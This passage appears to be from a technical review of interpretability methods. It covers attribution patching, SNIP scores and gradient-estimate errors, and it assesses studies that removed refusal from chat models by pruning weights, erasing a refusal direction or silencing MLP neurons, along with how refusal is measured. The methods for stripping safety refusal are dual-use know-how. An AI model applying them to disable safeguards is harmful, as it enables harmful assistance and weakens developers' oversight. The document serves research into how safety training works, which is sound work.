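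The saving comes from the backward pass, which is also used in training. It starts from the score and works back through the layers with the chain rule, producing the gradient for every activation at once. The whole procedure takes two forward passes, which supply the activations, and one backward pass, however many sites there are. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, a 30,000-fold reduction.

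The estimates are additive, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. The actual effects may not be additive. For example, if a model refuses only when two heads are both active, replacing either one ends the refusal, and replacing the other as well has no further effect.

Nanda found that in GPT-2 Small the estimates matched real patching well for the outputs of individual heads and for most layer outputs, but poorly for the first MLP and the whole residual stream. This fits the formula's assumption that changes are small, since replacing the whole stream is usually a much larger change than replacing one head's output.

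### The same estimate for a weight

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, developed a similar estimate for weights in order to prune image classifiers, which means removing weights the network does not need. They multiplied each weight by a switch $c_j$, where 1 keeps the weight and 0 removes it. Testing every switch separately in a network with $m$ weights would take $m+1$ forward passes over the data. Instead, they calculated how fast the loss changes as each switch moves away from 1, which takes one forward and one backward pass for all the weights together. Because the switch multiplies the weight, this rate is the weight times its gradient.

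Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, applied the score to language models. Their loss $L$ measures how improbable the model finds a safe response to a harmful request, and the score of a weight is

$$\left| W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

averaged over many examples. It estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero, so it is attribution patching for a weight, with zero as the replacement value.

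In the two-by-two example of the previous section, the estimate equals each weight's contribution, so the weight that needs the smallest change when edited alone gets a SNIP score of zero. The absolute value also discards the effect's sign, so a weight that promotes refusal and one that opposes it can get the same score. That suits pruning, where both kinds are worth keeping, but a researcher looking for the weights that produce refusal needs the sign.

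### Why agreement between these methods is weak evidence

Suppose that a matrix turns an input $x$ into an output $y = Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to $y$. Raising the weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises the output $y_i$ by $\varepsilon x_j$, which changes the score by $g_i\,\varepsilon\,x_j$. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore the product of the gradient arriving from later layers and the activation arriving from earlier ones:

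$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial W} = g\,x^\top$$

For a prompt of several tokens, the gradient is the sum of one such product per token. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gradient's rank is therefore at most the number of tokens. For a 20-token request, the rank is at most 20, even if the matrix has millions of entries.

A weight edit $\Delta$ changes the matrix's output by $\Delta x$. To first order, the score changes by $g \cdot (\Delta x)$, which is the attribution patching formula with $\Delta x$ in place of the difference between two runs. A small weight edit thus acts like an activation patch whose replacement value the researcher is free to choose. For one matrix and one token, the three methods calculate the following:

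| Method | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching of the output | $g \cdot (y' - y)$ |
| SNIP score of one weight, before the absolute value | $W_{ij}\, g_i\, x_j$ |
| Norm of the smallest edit that cancels the score | $\lvert s\rvert \,/\, (\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert)$ |

The formulas for the attribution score, the SNIP score and the smallest edit all contain $g$. Where $g$ is large, the two scores tend to be high and the edit tends to be short. SNIP and attribution patching are especially closely related. If both are computed from the same score, the SNIP products for all the weights in a matrix add up to $g \cdot y$, which is, apart from its sign, the attribution score for replacing the matrix's output with zero.

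If attribution patching ranks a head first and the smallest edit is in the same head, the second result adds little to the first, because both reflect the score's sensitivity to that head's output. Running the edited model provides new evidence, but only that the head can control refusal.

The methods can still disagree, because attribution patching also depends on how the activations differ between the two requests. If an MLP's output is the same for both, its attribution is zero, but a small edit there might still end refusal. Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it separates how much a site can change the score from how much it helps distinguish the two requests.

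The shared gradient may also bias both searches toward sites that can write the opening of a refusal and away from sites that recognize harm. Katz and colleagues show that when the loss concerns the next token, the gradient enters the last layer as a mixture of vocabulary vectors, dominated by the target word's vector. The residual stream carries a copy of this gradient to every earlier layer. The same holds for a refusal score that compares two opening words, so part of the gradient at every layer points directly at those words.

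### When the gradient is near zero but the effect is large

Kramár and colleagues found two ways that attribution patching misses important sites. One is saturation, which is common in attention. An attention head computes how much to read from each earlier token by applying the softmax function to a set of match scores. Once one token has nearly all the attention, small changes in the scores have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change can still move the attention to another token.

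In a simple example, an attention head splits its attention between two tokens. The token that matters for refusal gets a share $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = wx$. The weight $w$ is 4, and the input $x$ is 2 on the harmful request and −0.5 on the harmless one, so $z$ is 8 and −2. The refusal score is $s = 10\,\sigma(z)$, and the model refuses when $s$ is above 5.

On the harmful request the head gives the token 99.97% of its attention, and the slope of the score with respect to $z$ is only 0.0034. Patching in the harmless value changes $z$ by −10, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.034. In reality the score falls from 9.997 to 1.192 and the model stops refusing. The same slope misleads the other two methods:

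| Quantity | Estimate from the gradient | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score after patching in the harmless value | −0.034 | −8.80 |
| Fall in score when $w$ becomes zero (SNIP) | 0.027 | 5.00 |
| Smallest change to $w$ that ends refusal | 745 | 4 |

All three estimates wrongly imply that the head hardly matters. If we start from the harmless request instead, the slope is 1.05, so the predicted change is 10.5, fairly close to the true 8.80.

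Kramár and colleagues correct for saturation by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, attention falls by 0.88 and each unit of attention contributes 10 points, so the corrected estimate is −8.80. Correcting all the heads together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, the correction removed most of the serious misses among attention components.

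The other failure is cancellation, which can happen when a site's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is +1, but a 10% error in the indirect effect, making it −9.9, shrinks the estimated total to +0.1. To guard against this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. This helps most with a single pair of prompts, because cancellation tends to vary between pairs and averaging over many of them already removes much of the problem.

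Even without these corrections, attribution patching found the most important sites with less compute than the other methods tested, in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The tests involved predicting a city's country, a name, or the choice between "a" and "an". These all come down to a single token, but whether a model will refuse is harder to reduce to one.

### How closely the estimates match real patching

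Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to the connections between components. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, they compared each connection's estimated effect with the effect measured by patching it. A straight line fit the results weakly, accounting for 27% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.27$). Its slope was 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

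The slope is poor evidence for that conclusion. In an ordinary least-squares fit, a weak correlation flattens the line even when neither set of numbers is larger overall. With an $R^2$ of 0.27, a slope of 0.531 implies that the estimated and true effects had almost the same spread. Swapping the two variables would give a slope of about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would suggest that the estimates were too small. The connections with unusually high estimates provide better evidence. When the researchers gradually moved the activation from one value to the other for these connections, the score levelled off along the way, so the score's initial slope did exaggerate the effect.

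Despite the weak fit, ranking connections by their estimates was the best way to recover known circuits (sets of components that together carry out a task) in two of three tasks. Recovering a circuit only requires ranking its connections above the rest, so estimates can be useful even when they are far from the true sizes. However, Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits they used as the standard, which earlier work had found by hand, are imperfect.

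They also warn that attribution patching does not work with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. This divergence is zero before any intervention and can never be negative, so the original model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every site a score of zero. A gradient search for a weight edit using this measure would have the same problem at its first step.

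Attribution patching can be even less accurate in other models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between estimated and true effects ($r = 0.089$) in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Attribution patching predicted that changing the direction named in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but real patching showed a negative effect.

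Nanda observed that attribution patching, though less accurate than real patching, can still flag a head that has a backup. Real patching triggers the backup, which hides the head's contribution, but the linear estimate does not fully capture this compensation. If several heads can each sustain refusal, attribution patching might therefore find one that single patches miss.

### Correcting the estimate

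Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature, which is how fast the slope itself changes. If $d = a' - a$ is the difference between the two activations, then

$$I = \nabla_a s \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H\, d + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second depends on everything between the site and the output. Zhang and Wang found that curvature across the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched component itself, and almost unrelated to it. Adding the second term takes one more backward pass for each site.

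They tested the correction on attention heads. One task was to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and another was to complete facts. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | Corrected in five steps |
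|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction worked well for names in the two larger improvements shown, but it hardly helped with facts, where errors stayed at around half the range. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one brought the error back down.

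One correction may not be enough for a saturated head. In the worked example, the second-order term is −0.17, which moves the estimate from −0.03 to −0.20, still far from the actual effect of −8.80. The term is small because the curve is so flat at the starting point that its curvature is tiny too. Five steps give an estimate of −9.5 because the later steps reach the part where the curve falls steeply.

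Zhang and Wang also predict which estimates are unreliable by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. They suggest flagging a component when this ratio exceeds 0.3. The ratio for the saturated head is 5, so the method would flag it, even though a single correction cannot repair the estimate. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. These figures imply that about one in six of all components had such an error.

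Such errors can change which sites a researcher investigates. One GPT-2 head known to detect repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect in the names task. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised it to 12th. Without the correction, a researcher who tested only the top 20 estimates would have missed this head.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's errors are concentrated in a few components and recur across prompts. In an illustration with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error on test prompts, and the components with large errors on one set of prompts also had large errors on another. Averaging over more prompts will not remove an error that recurs in the same direction, and it can make a ranking look stable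 even though an important head is ranked wrongly.

Recurring errors are also easier to correct. The researchers ran 256 real patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B. They used 64 to measure the typical error, shifted the untested estimates by that amount, and used the other 192 on the neurons with the highest estimates. This lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the highest estimates. Corrections learned on earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for factual completion, but in one model they raised it by 52% for names.

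Before any correction, the total error in that study's estimates for neurons was small, between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total effect. The figure is not directly comparable with those for attention heads, but it fits Nanda's observation that the method works best for small parts. An estimate for one neuron may therefore be more reliable than one for a head or a layer, provided that the intervention keeps the neuron's activation between its values in the two runs. Kazemi and colleagues held neurons at abnormal values, and a slope measured under normal conditions may poorly predict the effect of doing so.

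Relevance patching keeps the difference between the two activations but changes the rules of the backward pass. The forward calculation stays the same, and a modified gradient replaces the ordinary one (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). Like the other corrections, relevance patching estimates the effect of an intervention without carrying it out.

### A list of candidates to test

Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, which more rigorous methods should then test. Kramár and colleagues rank all the sites by their estimated effects, then actually patch the highest-ranked ones in order. Overestimating a site's effect wastes only one run, because patching it corrects the error, but a site whose effect is badly underestimated may rank too low to be patched at all. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining sites, which lets them put a statistical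 limit on how large a missed effect could be.

Testing candidates one at a time does not show that the list is complete. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend replacing the activations everywhere outside the proposed set and checking whether the behaviour survives. For refusal, the replacement activations come from harmless requests, and the researcher checks whether the model still refuses. If it does not, the list is missing something that refusal needs, possibly a saturated head with a near-zero gradient.

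## Small edits that have been found to remove refusal

Researchers have removed refusal from chat models by deleting selected weights, erasing a single direction from the residual stream, or silencing selected MLP neurons. Each result shows that the edited part of the model can control refusal. Any stronger conclusion depends on what the edit left intact and what the researchers compared it with.

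### Deleting weights that matter for refusal but not for other tasks

Wei and colleagues studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They computed each weight's SNIP score twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. They then set to zero the weights that ranked high for refusing but not for ordinary tasks.

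Before the deletion, the 7-billion-parameter model refused every harmful request in the test under normal use. After losing fewer than 3% of its weights, it refused fewer than 10% of those requests. Its average accuracy on six standard tests of reasoning and reading stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. The larger model behaved similarly.

A model whose accuracy falls from 0.58 to 0.5 has lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the six tests offer two possible answers and three offer four. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers removed a few of the independent directions in which each matrix can write, instead of single weights. This did less damage. One such edit raised the attack success rate to 71% under normal use and left accuracy at 0.58.

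Deleting less than 1% of the weights weakened the model's refusal but did not remove it. In normal use, the model usually still refused more than 70% of requests. However, attacks almost always succeeded when the attacker added an optimized string of text to the request, or sampled five replies and needed only one to comply.

Deleting a weight is a form of ablation, so these results are evidence that refusal depends on the deleted weights. Further evidence from the same study is that the 7-billion-parameter model kept refusing in normal use even after Wei and colleagues deleted about half of its weights, starting with those that ranked lowest for safety. They also found that the activations of more than half of the attention heads they tested could be used to identify harmful requests with over 95% accuracy. Removing the most accurate heads ended refusal less effectively than removing the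 selected weights, which suggests that refusal did not especially need many of the places where information about harm was available.

The evidence for dependence has two gaps. The test requests came from the same benchmark as the requests used to choose the weights, so the experiment does not show that the effect extends to other kinds of harm. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, so a nonsensical reply counted as a successful attack.

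Wei and colleagues call the selected weights "safety-critical regions" and suggest that safety is brittle because these regions are so sparse. This treats the weights as the place where safety training is stored. Supporting that claim would require comparing them with the base model's weights.

### Why the separation step partly decides the answer

Wei and colleagues also deleted the top-ranked safety weights without first excluding those that matter for ordinary tasks. The model again stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important direction from each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38. The researchers suggest that a model in that state may stop refusing because it can no longer write grammatical text.

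Most of the weights that matter most for refusal are also needed for the model's other abilities. This is unsurprising, because a model has to process a request before it can refuse it. The separation step discards these shared weights and keeps the rest. If refusal relied on 30 out of 100 weights, and 27 of those 30 also served general ability, the method would report a safety region of 3%, even though refusal used 30%.

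The step makes it likely in advance that the selected set will be small and matter little for ordinary tasks. It does not guarantee that deleting the set will end refusal, which makes that part of the result a real finding. The researchers tried many cut-offs and compared methods only among sets smaller than 3%, so the figure describes a set that was large enough to end refusal, not how much of the model takes part in refusing.

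The choice of ordinary tasks also affects which weights are deleted. Wei and colleagues filtered safety-related examples out of their ordinary instructions, so nothing in the separation step protected weights that help the model reason about harm. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of deletion to Qwen2.5-14B and asked the model to explain why certain requests were harmful. It still wrote coherently, but its reasons were wrong. It objected to a request about pirating software because the phrase was ambiguous, and to cyberattacks because they are expensive. The deleted weights had evidently helped the model reason about harm as well as refuse, which none of the six standard tests would have revealed.

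Orgad and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which weights to delete from Llama-3.1-8B. The first, used earlier by Wei and colleagues, selects weights that make refusals more likely. The second selects weights that make harmful answers less likely. The second set was about 2,600 times smaller than the first and the two overlapped by only 0.02%, yet deleting either one reduced refusal to a similar degree. The apparent size of the safety region can therefore change by a factor of thousands depending on how the weights are selected, and there is no more reason to call one set the refusal mechanism than the other.

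The selected weights also vary with the examples used to select them. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection with ten different sets of harmful requests. They measured overlap as the number of weights that all ten selections shared, divided by the number that appeared in at least one. In one representative setting, the overlap for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was 0.29 before the separation step and 0.18 after it.

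Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. The overlap of 0.29 shows more agreement than it seems to, because a weight had to appear in all ten selections to count, and random selections of that size would have practically no overlap. The overlap fell to 0.18 after the separation step because the step removed a larger proportion of the shared weights than of the unshared ones. The weights on which all ten selections agreed were therefore more likely than the rest to be general-purpose, and those that remained depend most on the choice of examples.

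*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by examining groups of directions in weight space instead of single weights. The directions that strongly affected behaviour amplified useful and harmful behaviour alike. It may still be possible to find a small edit that affects refusal more than anything else, as Wei and colleagues did, but that does not mean the model itself keeps refusal separate from its other abilities.

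### Freezing the selected weights

Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on a few ordinary, harmless examples can accidentally weaken refusal. If the selected weights were enough to produce refusal, a developer could protect a model by freezing them during later training. Wei and colleagues tested this in the 7-billion-parameter model. They froze the top-ranked safety weights, fine-tuned the rest on a few harmless examples and measured the attack success rate.

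| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Training on 100 ordinary examples still produced an attack success rate of 89% when two thirds of all weights were frozen, including those ranked most important for safety. This is evidence that the frozen weights cannot produce refusal alone, but refusal may still depend on them together with other weights.

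Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Their result also fits two other explanations. Training may have changed earlier weights, so that the frozen ones no longer received the signals they respond to. Or the frozen weights may have kept promoting refusal while the rest of the model promoted compliance more strongly.

Freezing did help when there were only ten examples, lowering the success rate from 53% to 23%. However, the researchers did not compare this with freezing an equal number of randomly chosen weights. Fine-tuning a third of the weights may simply change a model less than fine-tuning all of them.

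*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) located a band of layers that could restore refusal, froze that band during harmful fine-tuning, and compared the result with a matched freeze. This control was needed because the band could be large, covering 18 of 32 layers in one case. Under strong fine-tuning, freezing the band did not preserve refusal in any of the models. In a repeat of an earlier published defence, refusal fell to 1% or less whether or not the layers were frozen.

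Freezing the located layers was more useful against lighter fine-tuning. Refusal stayed near its original level in a Llama model and OLMo-2-7B, and partly survived in Tulu and Qwen models. In all four, average refusal was higher than with freezing the matched control layers, so the located layers mattered more. The strength of the fine-tuning may also explain some of the disagreement in earlier work. Li and colleagues note that two groups reported that freezing a safety region preserves safety, while Wei and colleagues reported the opposite.

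The rates of refusals and safe answers also diverged in these experiments. Under strong fine-tuning, freezing reduced the share of replies that an automated classifier judged unsafe but did not restore recognizable refusals to their original level. Counting only refusal phrases would therefore miss the reduction in unsafe replies.

### One direction in each of thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's activations instead of a set of weights. In each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they found a direction along which the average activation differs between harmful and harmless requests. Each model had its own direction, but in all five model families and under two kinds of safety training, erasing it throughout the model lowered refusal and adding it at one layer caused refusal.

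The edit did much less damage than deleting weights. In the largest model of each family, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

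A broader test complicates the claim that the direction is necessary. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests on which the attack succeeded, with and without each model's default system prompt.

| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Direction erased, with system prompt | Direction erased, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
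| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

In the Qwen models, erasing the direction worked equally well with and without the system prompt. In Llama-2 70B, the attack failed on more than 95% of requests when the system prompt was present, even though the direction could no longer appear anywhere in the residual stream. Some of these failures may have been useless answers rather than refusals. But if most were refusals, the model had another way to refuse, which the safety instructions in the system prompt could activate. Arditi and colleagues found that the content of the prompt did not fully explain the difference between the two families. Calling the direction "necessary" for refusal therefore seems too strong, at least for Llama 2, unless the conditions are stated.

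Arditi and colleagues also studied refusal without editing the model. They used adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. In Qwen 1.8B, they measured how strongly the refusal direction was present with an adversarial suffix, with a random suffix of the same length, and with no suffix. The direction remained strong with the random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level seen on harmless requests. With the adversarial suffix, the attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

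The direction weakened in an unedited model just when refusal failed. This is valuable evidence because an artificial intervention can affect behaviour through a signal the model does not normally use. The evidence comes from only one small model and one suffix, and the suffix could have changed other signals that affected refusal more.

The experiments support the claims that refusal depends on the direction under most of the tested conditions and that the direction, in combination with the rest of the model, can produce refusal. They do not establish that this is the only direction with such effects. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof, and they acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. They do not claim to know what the model computes, though readers could infer that they do from the paper's title, in which refusal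 "is mediated by a single direction".

### When an activation edit is also a weight edit

The equivalence between erasing the refusal direction and editing the weights follows from how matrices multiply. Let $P$ be the operation that removes the part of a vector that points along the direction. If a matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output, then

$$P(Wx) = (PW)\,x$$

Erasing the direction from the output of $W$ is therefore the same as replacing $W$ with $PW$. Applying $P$ to every matrix and constant term that writes into the residual stream keeps the direction out of the stream. Arditi and colleagues use this equivalence to apply their results on activations to a permanently edited model.

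The equivalence helps because a weight edit can end refusal either by removing an existing signal or, as in the two-by-two example, by adding one that cancels it. Replacing $W$ with $PW$ can only remove part of that matrix's output, so this edit is a true ablation of the direction.

The size of the edit also depends heavily on how it is measured. In a model with seven billion weights, the edit can alter more than a billion of them, yet a single vector of 4,096 numbers can specify it completely. It therefore changes many more weights than the 3% that Wei and colleagues deleted, but takes far fewer values to describe.

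Silencing an MLP neuron by setting its activation to zero is also exactly equivalent to setting its output weights to zero, because the neuron affects the residual stream only through those weights. Kazemi and colleagues found that a single neuron can suffice to bypass refusal, but they held the neuron at an abnormal value instead of silencing it, so their finding supports only the claim that the neuron can control refusal.

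### Silencing neurons that respond to harmful requests

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) identifies the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless prompts. Depending on the model, that is from about a hundred to more than two thousand neurons. The method, called contrastive neuron attribution, uses no gradients, so it is a useful check on studies that use them.

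They silenced the selected neurons in eight instruction-tuned models and measured how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% | 36% |
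| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% | 90% |

Refusal fell by more than half in six of the eight models. Average accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within one point of its original level, and the replies did not become repetitive.

But fewer refusals did not always mean more compliance. When another language model graded how fully the replies complied, scores rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models. Many Llama replies apparently avoided the usual refusal phrases without giving the requested help.

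The baseline figures also vary between experiments. In a second experiment, the unedited Llama-3.2-1B refused 43% of the harmful requests instead of 90%. Herring and colleagues attribute the difference to using fewer prompts to select the neurons, but that cannot affect a model in which no neuron has been silenced. Something else in the measurement must have changed, so small differences between these models are not very reliable.

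Herring and colleagues report that silencing neurons chosen in the same way did not meaningfully change refusal in base models. From this comparison, which is central to their argument, they conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing ability to distinguish harmful prompts into "a sparse, targetable refusal gate". But the base models refused only about 12% of requests on average before the intervention, and 8% after it. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B did refuse often enough for a fall to be visible, and its refusal rate fell from 35% to 21%. That is a relative fall of 40%, which is larger than the one in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B.

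The base and instruction-tuned versions of each model also shared few of the selected neurons. Of the 200 neurons ranked highest for refusal, the two versions had only 17 in common in Llama-3.2-1B and 28 in Qwen2.5-3B. The experiment therefore found mostly different neurons in similar layers, rather than following a fixed group of neurons as their function changed.

Even the similarity in layers may have little to do with refusal. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the last three layers contained 87% of the top refusal neurons, but also 86.5% of those selected for a task about capital cities and 82.5% of those selected for a task about grammar. Ranking neurons by raw differences in activation may favour layers where activations are large. The sample prompts are also ambiguous because they contrast picking a lock with baking a cake, which differ in subject as well as in harmfulness.

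The study gives good evidence of control. It also gives some evidence of dependence, because silencing a neuron removes its contribution. Herring and colleagues also took it as evidence about storage and computation, claiming that fine-tuning builds refusal into these neurons and that they act as a gate. Supporting those claims would require testing the same neurons before and after training, and showing what they respond to apart from the subject of the request.

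### What a random control can rule out

Herring and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. Such a comparison would show whether silencing any 0.1% of neurons reduces refusal, but it can be too easy a test for a selected set to pass. Orgad and colleagues demonstrate this in experiments with the opposite aim, in which they deleted weights that help a model produce harmful answers. As a control, they deleted random weights, with the same number in every matrix as the selected set and almost the same distribution of magnitudes. This had no measurable effect, which they had expected because very few individual weights in a large model matter much by themselves.

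In a second, stricter control, Orgad and colleagues kept the highest-ranked weights and deleted an equally large group ranked just below them. This also reduced harmful answers, though less than deleting the top group did, and in Llama-3.1-8B the difference was modest. The boundary of the selected set was therefore partly arbitrary. They describe the selected weights as necessary but not sufficient, since a model that kept only those weights could not function.

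When the selected neurons cluster in a few layers, the control neurons should come from the same layers. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used a same-layer control in an experiment that installed refusal instead of removing it. Editing selected rows of weights made models refuse requests involving hate and crime, while editing random rows in the same layers did not, so the effect depended on which rows were edited and not only on their layer. A similar control would help settle whether the effect that Herring and colleagues found depends on the particular neurons they selected or merely on those neurons being in influential layers.

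Components that seem critical for refusal can turn out to matter no more than randomly chosen ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used activation patching, one pair of prompts at a time, to identify components that seemed critical for refusal in a model that processes both images and text. Pruning 30 of them left the model with a coherent refusal rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.6% after random ablations. The study counted incoherent replies separately, so broken output was not mistaken for refusal or compliance.

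## Checking whether the decision changed or only the wording

A model that no longer writes "I can't help with that" may give the requested help, decline in other words, open with a different word and then decline, or write nonsense. Depending on the measure, any of these can count as the removal of refusal, but the model has complied only if it gives the help.

### Four measures and their errors

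Phrase matching searches a response for stock refusals such as "I cannot", so it counts nonsense as compliance. *REFLECTOR* (2026) points out that it also counts an unusual refusal, such as "I think it's illegal to do so", as a successful attack. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), the phrase matcher missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on the model's training. It missed the largest share in the models with the lowest measured refusal rates, so part of the apparent difference between models came from the matcher. Evaluations of weight edits are especially prone to this error because an edit may change the wording that the matcher looks for.

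A judge model is a second language model that reads the reply and labels it. It can recognize an unusual refusal, but it makes other mistakes. In the same study, a person checked 56 replies that the safety classifier Llama Guard had labelled unsafe. Only 39 gave harmful help. Nine did not address the request, seven were refusals and one was garbled. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that Llama Guard also tends to rate incoherent text as low-risk. A model that an edit has broken can thus look compliant to a phrase matcher and safe to a judge. (Arditi and colleagues report both a refusal score and a safety score, which at least makes such a conflict visible.)

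The first-token logit gap compares the logits for refusal openings with those for helpful ones. Attribution patching uses this kind of refusal score. It takes a single forward pass and gives a continuous number, so it suits searches over many sites, but it ignores everything after the first token. When Yeo and colleagues chose features by their estimated effect on the first token alone, the features were often irrelevant.

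General-ability tests are meant to catch a model that has broken down. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, erased 500 directions from the activations of a model that reads both images and text. The refusal rate, measured by phrase matching, fell by 27 points, but the model had stopped working, as shown by a 1,083% rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. But a good score does not rule out breakdown, because a model can pick the right letter in a multiple-choice test and still write garbled replies to harmful requests. Checking the replies themselves is safer. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) did this in *Minionese*, discarding very short replies and replies in the wrong language before scoring the rest.

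| Edited model's reply to a harmful request | Phrase matching | First-token gap | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning without the stock phrase | Refusal lost | Smaller, perhaps still positive | Depends on the judge's instructions |
| "Sure", followed by a refusal in unusual words | Refusal lost | Refusal lost | Refusal kept |
| The requested help | Refusal lost | Usually refusal lost | Refusal lost |
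| Nonsense | Refusal lost | Unpredictable | Often rated safe |

### Fifty neurons and the stock refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for the MLP neurons behind refusal in Qwen3-4B, a chat model with about 350,000 of them. Their logit gap is

$$F = \bar z_{R} - \bar z_{A}$$

where $\bar z_R$ is the average logit of refusal openings such as "I" and "Sorry", and $\bar z_A$ that of affirmative openings such as "Sure" and "Here". A positive gap predicts a refusal. In three model families, this prediction matched the actual reply for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts.

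To rank the neurons, Liu and colleagues ran the model on each harmful prompt twice, the second time with letters swapped in the most telling words. A reader still understands the scrambled prompt, but the model receives different tokens. They scored each neuron $n$ as

$$I_n = (d \cdot w_n)\,(\tilde a_n - a_n)$$

In the first factor, $w_n$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, and $d$ is the average vocabulary vector of the refusal openings minus that of the affirmative ones. The second factor is the change in the neuron's activation between the two runs.

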